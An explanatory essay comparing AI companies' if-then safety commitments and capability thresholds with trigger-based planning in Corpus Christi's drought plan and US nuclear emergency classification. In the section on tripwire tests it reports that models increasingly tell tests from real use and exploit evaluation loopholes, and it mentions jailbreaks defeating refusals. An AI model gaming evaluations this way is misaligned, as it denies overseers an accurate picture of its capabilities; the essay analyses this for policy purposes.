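# If-then AI commitments compared with trigger-based planning in nuclear safety, pandemics, banking, export control and biology

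## What a trigger-based plan consists of

A trigger regime is a standing arrangement that ties a planned response to a defined condition. Nuclear plants, public-health agencies, bank supervisors, export-control offices and the bodies that review hazardous biology all use such arrangements. Since late 2023, some AI companies have made similar pledges, known as if-then commitments. If a model has a named dangerous capability, the company must have named safeguards in place or delay until it does.

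Every trigger regime has six parts. The first is a watched variable, which may be a quantity (the pressure in a vessel) or a state (a disease spreading from person to person). The second is an agreed way of measuring it. The third is a threshold, the value or description of the variable at which the response is due. The fourth is a determination, the formal decision by a named person or body that the variable has met the threshold. The fifth is the response, which is set out in writing beforehand. The sixth is a rule for standing down when the danger passes, or for revising the threshold if experience shows it is in the wrong place. Public argument tends to focus on the threshold, often because it is a number, but a regime can fail at any of its parts, as a recent drought in Texas showed.

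### A reservoir in Texas

Corpus Christi is a port and refining city on the Gulf of Mexico whose water system serves about 500,000 people. The Texas Administrative Code requires wholesale water suppliers to have a drought plan that states what they will monitor and the specific criteria for starting and ending each stage of the response. These parts are standard enough that the Guadalupe-Blanco River Authority (GBRA, 2021) set them out as a form, with blanks for the deciding official's title, the monitoring interval and the reasoning behind the triggers.

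In the City of Corpus Christi's *Drought Contingency Plan* (2025), the watched variable is the amount of water in two reservoirs, Choke Canyon and Lake Corpus Christi, as a percentage of their combined capacity. Staff monitor the reservoirs daily, and the City Manager, who runs the city's administration, checks supply and demand against the triggers every week. The thresholds are set at successive levels.

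| Stage | Starts when storage falls below | May end when storage rises above | Target cut in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Shortage Watch | 50% | 50%, for 15 days running | 5%, voluntary |
| Stage 1 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Stage 2 | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Stage 3 | 20% | 30% | 15% |

Each target comes with a list of restrictions. Sprinklers may run once a week in Stage 1 and once every other week in Stage 2, and nobody may water turf in Stage 3.

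The City Manager makes the determination and may also start or end any stage at any time at his discretion, so a reading below the threshold does not by itself restrict anyone. In December 2024, before the current version of the plan, combined storage reached 20 percent. The City of Corpus Christi announced in *Combined Lake Levels Fall to 20% Capacity* that it expected to declare Stage 3 mid-month, would issue only warnings until the new year, and would begin issuing citations in January. The delay of a few weeks probably mattered little in a drought that lasted years. Sometimes, though, a supervisor deliberately holds off acting when the variable has met the threshold or is plainly near it, which is called forbearance.

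The numbered stages end ten percentage points above the level at which they begin, so the rules don't switch on and off every few days when a reservoir hovers around 30 percent. As a result, different rules can apply at the same storage level. On August 4, 2026, the City Manager ended Stage 3 after 596 days and moved the city to Stage 2, with storage at about 36.9 percent, according to KRIS 6 News' *Corpus Christi ends 18-month Stage 3 water restrictions, moves to Stage 2*. He declared Stage 1 later that month, at 42.2 percent, as the same station reported in *Corpus Christi eases to Stage 1 water restrictions for the first time*. By October 26, storage had fallen to 37.6 percent, according to *Corpus Christi Water*, the home page of the city's utility. Stage 1 remained in force because Stage 2 does not return until storage drops below 30 percent.

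The city must review the plan at least every five years, and the drought hastened the next revision. KRIS 6 News' *Rockport to ease mandatory water restrictions after July rainfall* (2026) reports that officials said they would update the plan in the fall of 2026 so that it no longer relied on the two western reservoirs alone. By then a new groundwater program was producing 15 million gallons a day, which the storage percentage does not include. The threshold was less of a problem than the choice of variable, because the storage percentage had become a poorer guide to whether the city had enough water.

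The response turned out to be the weakest part. After Stage 3, the plan has a Level 1 Water Emergency, which begins when the City Manager determines that total supply will fall short of demand within 180 days. The plan provides for proportional cuts to all customers at that point and calls for preparations to begin during Stage 3, which started in December 2024. In May 2026, with storage around 8.5 percent, the council was still deciding on the cuts. KSAT's *Corpus Christi moves toward mandatory 25% cut in water use* (2026) describes a preliminary 7–2 vote for a version that raised the proposed household limit from 5,250 gallons a month to 6,000 and dropped the penalties for exceeding it. KEDT's *Corpus Christi delays water emergency declaration to December* (2026) reports that the council postponed its decision again a week later, partly to consult the association of apartment owners. The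 council approved the limits in early June, according to Lee's *Corpus Christi approves water limits, delays desalination vote* (2026). By August, average household use had fallen to 4,500 gallons a month, so the emergency limit would not have required the average household to use less.

### Why people commit in advance

The simplest reason is speed. A response takes time to put in place once somebody orders it, and the threshold has to allow for that time. Suppose the watched variable falls by *r* points a month, the response takes *T* months, and harm begins at level *H*. Then the threshold can be no lower than *H* + *rT*. A sprinkler ban takes days or weeks, so its threshold can be fairly low. New water supply takes years. Corpus Christi approved a plan for a seawater desalination plant in 2018, and according to Texas Public Radio's *How a bid to beat drought drove Corpus Christi to the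 brink* (2026), the city has since spent at least $50 million on it and still has no plant. The Texas Tribune's *Corpus Christi’s water crisis serves as a warning and a roadmap* (2026) attributes the near-crisis to slow delivery of new sources as well as to the drought itself. A reservoir level would have been a poor trigger for building anything on that scale, because by the time storage looked alarming, the order to build would already have been years late.

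People also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will hurt. In May 2026 the owners of Corpus Christi's apartment buildings knew that the draft would class them as commercial users, and the council had to bargain with them while the reservoirs were nearly empty. Much of the case for if-then commitments rests on the same point. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that those who expect a dangerous AI capability soon and those who doubt it will ever appear can accept the same commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond the testing. This advantage may not last, because the first sign that the threshold is near gives the doubters a reason to reopen the terms.

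Wishful thinking can also delay action. Bob Paulison, who heads the trade group of the region's large industrial water users, accused the city of "thinking that everything was OK until it was too late." He has an interest in blaming the city, but the pattern he describes also occurs elsewhere. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation*, a paper on species that survive in a single population, notes that conservationists often fail to intervene effectively in a decline even when they have the money and institutional backing, and names a lack of effective planning as a key cause. A threshold agreed in advance does not force officials to act, but it makes inaction visible because they must explain why they did not act when it was crossed.

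An advance commitment can also bind people to the wrong thing. Under the 2018 plan, Corpus Christi's refineries and chemical plants would pay for the desalination plant, and in exchange the city would not press them to use less water in dry spells. The desalination plant was never built, but the city still didn't press the companies to cut back during the drought, although they use more water than all the region's residents combined. The emergency cuts drafted in 2026 did apply to industry, but the drought surcharges in the 2025 plan still exempt large users who pay a fee.

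So it matters how well people understand the response when they commit to it. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* recommends threshold-based monitoring where managers are already very certain how the system will react to the planned action, such as burning or mowing a grassland once woody plants reach a set share of the cover. Where the action is irreversible and its success doubtful, waiting is itself valuable. The paper on threatened species treats the decision whether to take every remaining animal into captivity as an "optimal stopping" problem, a calculation of how long to delay a critical step while information comes in. The result is still a trigger fixed in advance, but it accounts for the value of waiting.

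### What a trigger can fire on

The Corpus Christi plan contains two kinds of trigger. Its Level 2 Water Emergency begins when demand already exceeds supply and pressure in the pipes is about to fail, for instance because a dam has broken or something has contaminated the source. This is an observed-hazard trigger, which fires on a harm or failure already under way. The storage stages also fit this category, though more loosely, since they respond to a drought already visible in the lakes. The Level 1 emergency, which would be declared while every tap in the city still runs, has an anticipatory trigger, which fires on a forecast, a simulated result or a latent ability before any harm occurs.

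Anticipatory triggers give people more time to act, but require them to act before the harm can be observed. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* describes this dilemma for wildlife managers. Evidence that a population has declined can justify action, but timely management often depends on earlier signs, such as the animals' health, and people often disagree about how much evidence is enough.

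Triggers also differ in how directly they measure what people care about. An input metric measures what goes into a system, or its hardware, as a proxy for what the system can do. A direct test examines the ability or effect itself. *Considering Fish as Recipients of Ecosystem Services Provides a Framework* makes a similar distinction in environmental monitoring, between triggers set on a stressor in the water and triggers set on the fish. A stressor above its limit suggests that the habitat may be inadequate, though the fish may be fine. Measurements of the fish that fall outside their own limits are better evidence that protection is failing, but the stressor is often easier to measure and can give earlier warning.

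For AI, the usual input metric is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is a set value of that number, and several laws use one to define a frontier model, a term that otherwise means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The direct approach starts from a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would call for further safeguards. Developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to judge whether it is at or near the threshold. Some evaluations are more direct than others. Nobody can run the Carnegie Endowment's ideal test for weapons risk, in which novices would try to build and release a real weapon with a model's help, so evaluators use safer exercises and, most often, sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

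### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger gives a false alarm when it fires although no harm was coming, and a missed alarm when it fails to fire in time for the response to help. Moving the threshold without changing the measurement reduces one error but increases the other, while better measurement can reduce both. If Corpus Christi raised its Stage 3 threshold from 20 to 30 percent, it would ban lawn watering in more dry spells that were about to end anyway. If it lowered the threshold to 10 percent, it would sometimes start saving water too late.

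The right threshold depends on how the cost of responding compares with the loss it could prevent. Suppose each response costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if harm was coming. If the probability of harm is *p*, responding is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, so the threshold is *p* = *C*/*L*. If the response costs a tenth of the loss, people should act at a 10 percent chance of harm, and nine in ten responses to readings exactly at the threshold will be unnecessary. Frequent false alarms therefore don't prove that the threshold is wrong, although they do wear out the patience of the people who pay for them.

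Forecasts make both errors harder to judge. In March 2026 Corpus Christi's water department presented five scenarios, in which the Level 1 emergency came as early as May or possibly not at all, according to KRIS 6 News' *Draft presentation obtained by KRIS 6 projects Corpus Christi water emergency*. The later draft kept only one scenario, with the emergency in September. In May the date moved to December. Spring rain then pushed it to September 2027 and July floods to September 2028, according to *Floods delay Corpus Christi's water emergency until 2028* (Martinez, 2026). The City of Corpus Christi's *Water Supply Dashboard* later gave September 2029. The city never declared the emergency. If it had declared one in May, based on the gloomiest scenario, many residents would have called it a false alarm by August, and in hindsight they would have been partly right. But storage had fallen to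 nearly 7 percent, and nobody in May could have known that the rain would come. The City Manager also gave part of the credit to new supplies and to households that had cut their use by a quarter, which shows that a warning can look false afterwards because people heeded it.

Capability evaluations are open to the same errors. The Carnegie Endowment points out that an evaluation may miss a dangerous capability that appears once someone prompts the model differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. An evaluation may also raise a false alarm if the model has memorized similar tasks from its training data. The primer suggests adding a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests show that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. A buffer makes missed alarms less likely but false alarms more likely.

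### Did AI's triggers need safety researchers?

The first company policies built on capability thresholds date from late 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment's primer reports little discussion of such ideas before then. The primer was written by someone who had helped develop them with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the ideas came in good part from AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. But Anthropic, one of the first companies to publish such a policy, modeled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and most of the rest would be familiar to a Texas water manager. It is therefore unclear whether the researchers supplied something regulators lacked or developed early what ordinary regulatory practice would have produced without them. Regulators plainly use thresholds, so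 the answer depends more on which kinds they have been willing to use. An AI capability threshold is meant to trigger action before harm occurs, and it relies on a direct test of what a system can do. If regulators in other fields have set triggers of that sort without a disaster forcing them to, they could probably have developed capability triggers for AI too. If they have mostly waited for observed hazards or relied on input metrics, the researchers' contribution looks much larger.

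## How an if-then commitment for AI works

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer explains if-then commitments through one example, a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer, and METR had argued publicly for such commitments in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Companies have since published similar policies under other names, and "if-then commitments" is the general term.

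The example concerns the risk that a model could greatly increase the number of people able to build such a weapon. Few people have the expertise now, and fewer still would want to use it that way. One estimate given to the US Congress was that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that could do an expert adviser's job would make that help available to everyone with access to the model.

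### The tripwire and its tests

Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a "tripwire". In the example, a model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his footnotes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he counts more than 10 percent, for instance, as a substantial chance. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output, as a reference point.

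In the ideal experiment, researchers would recruit people of this kind, give them basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model, and tell them to make and release the weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. Some novices might make fair progress with a textbook, so researchers would need to compare the two groups to measure what the model adds.

Since nobody can run this experiment, evaluators need substitutes. Participants can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, but such trials are slow and expensive. Researchers can also put a human expert in the model's place. Some participants message a specialist on Slack while others work without one, and the researchers note where the specialist's help makes a difference. This shows which steps hold novices back, though it doesn't measure what any particular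 model can do. Researchers can then use the transcripts to build quick automated tests, such as asking a model to diagnose a problem from a participant's photograph. The comparison might also show that expert advice doesn't help novices much, which would make the scenario less worrying.

The tests that are easiest to run, sets of chemistry and biology questions, are much less demanding than the tripwire task. A model that does worse on them than a person with a search engine is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be one. As models improve, these tests become less reassuring. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, he argued,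 developers should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability, because they would have no better way to find out.

Harder tests may not solve the whole problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can also cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability.

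The timing of tests also matters because a model can keep improving between them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a test whenever a model's effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute measures the scale of training, counting better algorithms as well as more computing power. The company set its warning level a factor of six below the level of concern, so a model that just missed the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still stay below the level of concern.

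### Safeguards, delay and the escape clause

Under the commitment in the Carnegie Endowment primer, once a model has the tripwire capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A developer needs both deployment safeguards and secure model weights. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could often get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training, so even jailbreak-proof refusals would be of little use if the weights were easy to steal. For the same reason, a developer could hardly meet the deployment condition after publishing the weights. A "red team" tests the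 deployment safeguards by attacking them, and certifies them only if it fails to break them.

A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when the model first triggers the warning tests. The pause could be expensive, and it may achieve little if a less careful rival continues.

METR drafted an escape clause for that case. A developer could continue if it had strong reason to think that others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models and had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would also have to work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself, and tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. This admission would make the clause embarrassing to invoke, which is presumably part of its purpose.

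Commitments this demanding suit only some risks. The tripwire is an anticipatory trigger, so it is most justified where the first disaster would be too harmful to wait for and learn from. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real likelihood of more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt a quick and easy one as soon as the risk seems plausible. AI-assisted fraud might fail the damage test, since banks could improve their defenses after the early incidents.

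### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how they had chosen them, and monitor how close their models came to them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. Home governments would have a say "as appropriate", but the companies kept the decision. The pledge did not require capability thresholds, because companies could instead define thresholds by estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine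 of them had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

### How three companies fill the six parts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to publish detailed frameworks. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was still applying its framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability.

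| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched variable | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; potential for sabotage; automation of research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Measurement | Evaluations and other evidence, published in a Risk Report every three to six months | Capability evaluations | "Early warning" evaluations before a new model's first release and after important gains |
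| Threshold | A written description for each danger | High and Critical levels | Tracked and Critical levels, with alert thresholds ahead of the Critical ones |
| Determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, with expert advice |
| Response | Company plan for each threshold, beside recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | A response plan, usually with security and deployment safeguards |
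| Standing down or revision | Board approves changes to the policy | New evidence can reopen an assessment | Periodic review; staff can move alert thresholds |

Anthropic's design has changed the most. From 2023 it used biosafety-style levels, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which matched a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. At ASL-3, for example, terrorists and criminals should be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

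Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry standard on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The two standards differ most clearly on novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect its models even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats.

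The company still commits to delay in some circumstances. One is when it has or is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Still, this policy reverses METR's escape clause, under which delay was the rule and competition might justify an exception.

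OpenAI cut its four levels to two, High and Critical, in 2025. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a capability is High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. The High level is fairly close to Karnofsky's model, since it ties a described capability to safeguards required before release. The Critical level is less complete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Corpus Christi had a similar problem, since its plan included the trigger for a Level 1 emergency long before the council agreed on the cuts.

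Google DeepMind's framework is most detailed about its warning system. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn staff if a model might reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then judge how close the model is and prepare a response plan, but they may wait until the model reaches that level to choose specific safeguards. They may also accept a model's remaining risk partly because other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards. If they decide that the model is still far from the Critical level and its risks remain acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Moving it is a sensible way to handle a false alarm, but the company that would bear the burden of the response also decides whether the alarm was false. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new Tracked levels, which cover significant risks that arise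 before the Critical levels, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic also leaves the determination to its executives. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a decision only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust requests one.

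Some of the watched variables are not strictly capabilities. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more to do. Its automated-research threshold depends partly on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if progress doubles, the doubling plausibly comes largely from automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. This threshold is closer to an observed-hazard trigger than the weapons tripwire is, because an acceleration already under way can trigger it.

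### Why companies don't use a probability limit

Aviation and nuclear regulators often set numerical limits on how likely an accident may be, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls risk thresholds. The paper cites the US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

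In principle, they prefer risk thresholds to capability thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also lets the company choose the cheapest effective safeguard. A capability is only one part of a risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

The 10 percent chance of success in Karnofsky's tripwire is the chance for somebody who tries. If ten people tried each year, about one a year would succeed, but if one person tried each decade, about one a century would succeed. The capability would be the same in both cases, but the risk would be 100 times higher in the first.

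To enforce a risk threshold, a company would need a decent estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood. Companies know their models but lack governments' intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that wanted a low estimate could probably find a respectable way to get one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similarly indirect way when they consider new general requirements for plants.

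Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the problem with AI developers at a workshop during the 2025 Paris summit. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants pointed out that AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. That reply answers the point about novelty well, but it is weaker on the point about many uses, because a reactor has a narrow purpose and most of its accident scenarios don't require anyone to cause harm deliberately.

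The established limits also reflect less agreement than their precision suggests. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

### Whether the thresholds can be compared

Anterola and colleagues found that governments and rival companies often can't tell whether two companies' capability thresholds mean the same thing, which makes the thresholds harder to rely on. The three companies' thresholds differ in wording and scope, and companies often use private tests, so outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

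Cyber risk shows the problem. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold, in the 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues compared, required enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on the harm that would follow, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. OpenAI's Critical level had no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, and the table of thresholds in its July 2026 policy still doesn't include one.

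Anterola and colleagues worry that companies with strict thresholds will come under pressure to match the loosest. They propose a common minimum, which any company could exceed, and for misuse they would base it on expected harm. For each method of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The formula subtracts the harm expected without AI to get the harm that AI adds. It then adjusts for access, because a model that anyone can download may do more harm than the same model behind a company's controls. This puts both companies' cyber thresholds on one scale, but the inputs are very uncertain. Worldwide cyber harm without AI is estimated at $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other values are the paper's own illustrative guesses.

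They found it easier to set a threshold for automated AI research, where one based on the rate of AI progress could cover the language of all three companies. For biological weapons, the danger in Karnofsky's original example, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

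## Nuclear plants: emergency action levels

Two US nuclear plants that have similar accidents should declare the same level of emergency, even if different companies run them. AI companies' thresholds are harder to compare, partly because each company writes its own. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires every nuclear plant's emergency plan to include a standard scheme for classifying emergencies. The industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, publishes a model scheme, and *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012) is its sixth revision. Each plant fills in values that suit its design but otherwise follows the model as closely as it can. The NRC has endorsed the model as an acceptable way to meet its rules. So the nuclear industry wrote many of its own triggers, as AI companies have, but it needed the NRC to accept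 them.

### From a reading to an evacuation

The scheme has four classes of emergency. An initiating condition is an event or plant state that fits the definition of one class. An emergency action level is the observable threshold that shows the condition exists. For example, one initiating condition for the highest class is a release of radioactive gas that would give people off site a dose above 1,000 millirem. Plant staff can establish that this condition exists from a high reading on a named radiation monitor for 15 minutes, a dose calculation that uses the actual weather, or a field survey. Other action levels use water levels, core temperatures or natural events such as earthquakes.

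| Class | Condition of the plant | Dose off site | Purpose of declaring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may have degraded, or a security threat has begun | No dose threshold | Bring the operating staff to readiness |
| Alert | Safety has or may have degraded substantially | Above 10 millirem | Make emergency staff available and inform the authorities |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Above 100 millirem | Staff the response centers, send out monitoring teams and put evacuation staff in position |
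| General Emergency | Severe core damage has happened or is imminent, and containment may fail | Above 1,000 millirem | Start planned measures to protect the public |

The doses in the table are for the whole body, and the limits for the thyroid are five times as high. The whole-body doses are based on the Environmental Protection Agency's guides, which recommend measures to protect the public at projected doses of 1,000 to 5,000 millirem. A General Emergency starts at 1,000 millirem, a Site Area Emergency at 100 and an Alert at 10. Lower thresholds would give more warning, but evacuations can injure people, so NEI treats exaggerating a threat as a risk too.

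The Emergency Director decides how to classify the emergency. In the first minutes, the control-room crew does the classification work, though they may have other critical tasks and little help. Later, directors in the plant's emergency centers can give it more attention, usually with advisers.

The plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have indications that it has crossed a threshold. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), it must then be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. State and local officials should therefore hear of the emergency within about half an hour of the first clear readings. The plant also reports the emergency to the NRC. It may recommend evacuation or other protective measures, but the public authorities decide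 whether to alert residents, and the plant must show that they can do so promptly.

The crew has 15 minutes to classify an emergency, but NEI warns that they may not put off classifying it while they try to fix it. If they correct a fault before they finish classifying it, however, they need not declare an emergency for that fault. Suppose the reactor fails to shut down automatically and the pumps that supply water to the steam generators also fail to start. If an operator quickly starts the pumps by hand, the plant classifies only the failed shutdown. This exception keeps a brief problem from triggering an unnecessary evacuation.

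When a threshold depends on a calculation or a laboratory analysis, the clock starts only when the result is available. Analyzing highly radioactive coolant can take several hours, so the scheme uses coolant samples as a backup to faster indications.

### Why the plant also watches its own equipment

Radiation monitors beyond a plant's fence would show a dangerous dose only after a release had begun. Appendix E of the NRC's reactor regulations (10 CFR Part 50) therefore requires emergency action levels to be based on conditions and instruments inside the plant as well as on monitoring on and off the site. Pressure, temperature and water level can show that a release is becoming more likely while the radioactive material is still inside.

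The radiation thresholds remain useful because some accidents may release radiation while leaving the reactor's barriers intact. One example is an accident in the spent fuel pool, which sits outside the reactor. NEI designed the equipment and radiation thresholds to overlap, so a reactor accident will often cross both at about the same time.

Even radiation monitor readings require some interpretation. Engineers work out in advance which reading corresponds to a given dose off site, using assumptions about the weather and the mixture of radioactive materials. The real dose may be higher or lower, so plant staff switch to a calculation based on actual conditions as soon as they have one.

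### How a leak becomes a General Emergency

Three barriers keep the radioactive material in a reactor's core away from the public. The fuel sits inside sealed metal tubes, known as cladding. The cladding sits inside the coolant system, which consists of the reactor vessel and the pipes that carry water through it. A containment building surrounds both. The scheme's fission product barrier matrix classifies each barrier as intact, potentially lost or lost, and combines the results:

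- A loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system is an Alert.
- A loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency.
- A loss of any two barriers, with a loss or potential loss of the third, is a General Emergency.

A containment problem alone doesn't produce an Alert under these rules, because the matrix gives more weight to the other two barriers. The example below uses NEI's model thresholds for a pressurized water reactor, whose coolant passes through steam generators to make steam in a separate circuit. It assumes no other threshold raises the emergency class sooner.

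| What the crew finds | Cladding | Coolant system | Containment | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak requires a standby pump | Intact | Potential loss | Intact | Alert |
| The leak requires emergency core cooling | Intact | Loss | Intact | Alert |
| Temperature at the core exit passes 700°F | Potential loss | Loss | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
| Temperature passes 1,200°F | Loss | Loss | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
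| Efforts to restore cooling have not worked after 15 minutes | Loss | Loss | Potential loss | General Emergency |

The leak starts in a section of pipe that the crew can't isolate. At first the pump in normal use replaces the lost water, but as the leak grows the crew has to start a standby pump. The coolant system is now potentially lost, and the plant declares an Alert. Some plants may instead set this threshold at a leak rate of 50 gallons a minute.

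If the leak grows until the plant needs its emergency cooling system, the coolant barrier is lost. The plant stays at Alert because the cladding and containment are still intact. The class rises only if the emergency system can't keep the core cool enough. At about 700°F, the heat can begin to damage the cladding, and the potential loss of a second barrier raises the class to Site Area Emergency.

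At about 1,200°F, the cladding counts as lost under the matrix, and the crew begins a procedure to restore cooling. The procedure is working if the temperature falls or the water level in the reactor rises. NEI allows 15 minutes for it to work because studies of severe accidents found that such procedures can stop the damage in a significant share of cases. If it doesn't work, the core will probably melt and threaten the containment, so the plant declares a General Emergency. The plant should declare one sooner if the crew can see that the procedure will fail.

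At that point the reactor has already suffered serious damage, but the containment may still be sound and little radiation may have escaped. Officials can therefore start to protect the public before the worst part of the accident.

The emergency level depends on the route of a leak as well as its size. If a steam generator tube leaks badly enough to require the standby pump, the plant normally declares an Alert. If the same steam generator is also losing steam outside the containment building, the plant declares a Site Area Emergency instead, because radioactive material can bypass the building.

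### How far ahead the scheme looks

The matrix includes some forecasting because a plant can classify a barrier as potentially lost while it still works. For instance, if the steam generators can no longer remove enough heat from the reactor, the plant counts both the cladding and the coolant system as potentially lost and declares a Site Area Emergency. It does this even if both barriers still work, because rising heat could damage the cladding and rising pressure could force water out of the coolant system.

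The Emergency Director can also act before the plant reaches a threshold. Under NEI's guidance, a change of class is imminent if conditions could lead the plant to a threshold within "a relatively short period of time". If the director judges that a change is imminent, the plant should declare the emergency as if it had already reached the threshold. NEI considers this most important for the higher classes, where declaring early gives the authorities more time to protect people. Similarly, if a threshold requires a condition to last 15 minutes, the director should declare the emergency as soon as it is clear that the condition will last that long.

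If an instrument fails or the accident develops in a way the matrix doesn't cover, the director may also use judgment to declare a barrier lost or potentially lost on the available evidence. The director should consider doing so if the crew can no longer monitor the barrier. This judgment has to fit the definitions of the four classes, whereas the Corpus Christi plan let its City Manager start or end any stage at his discretion.

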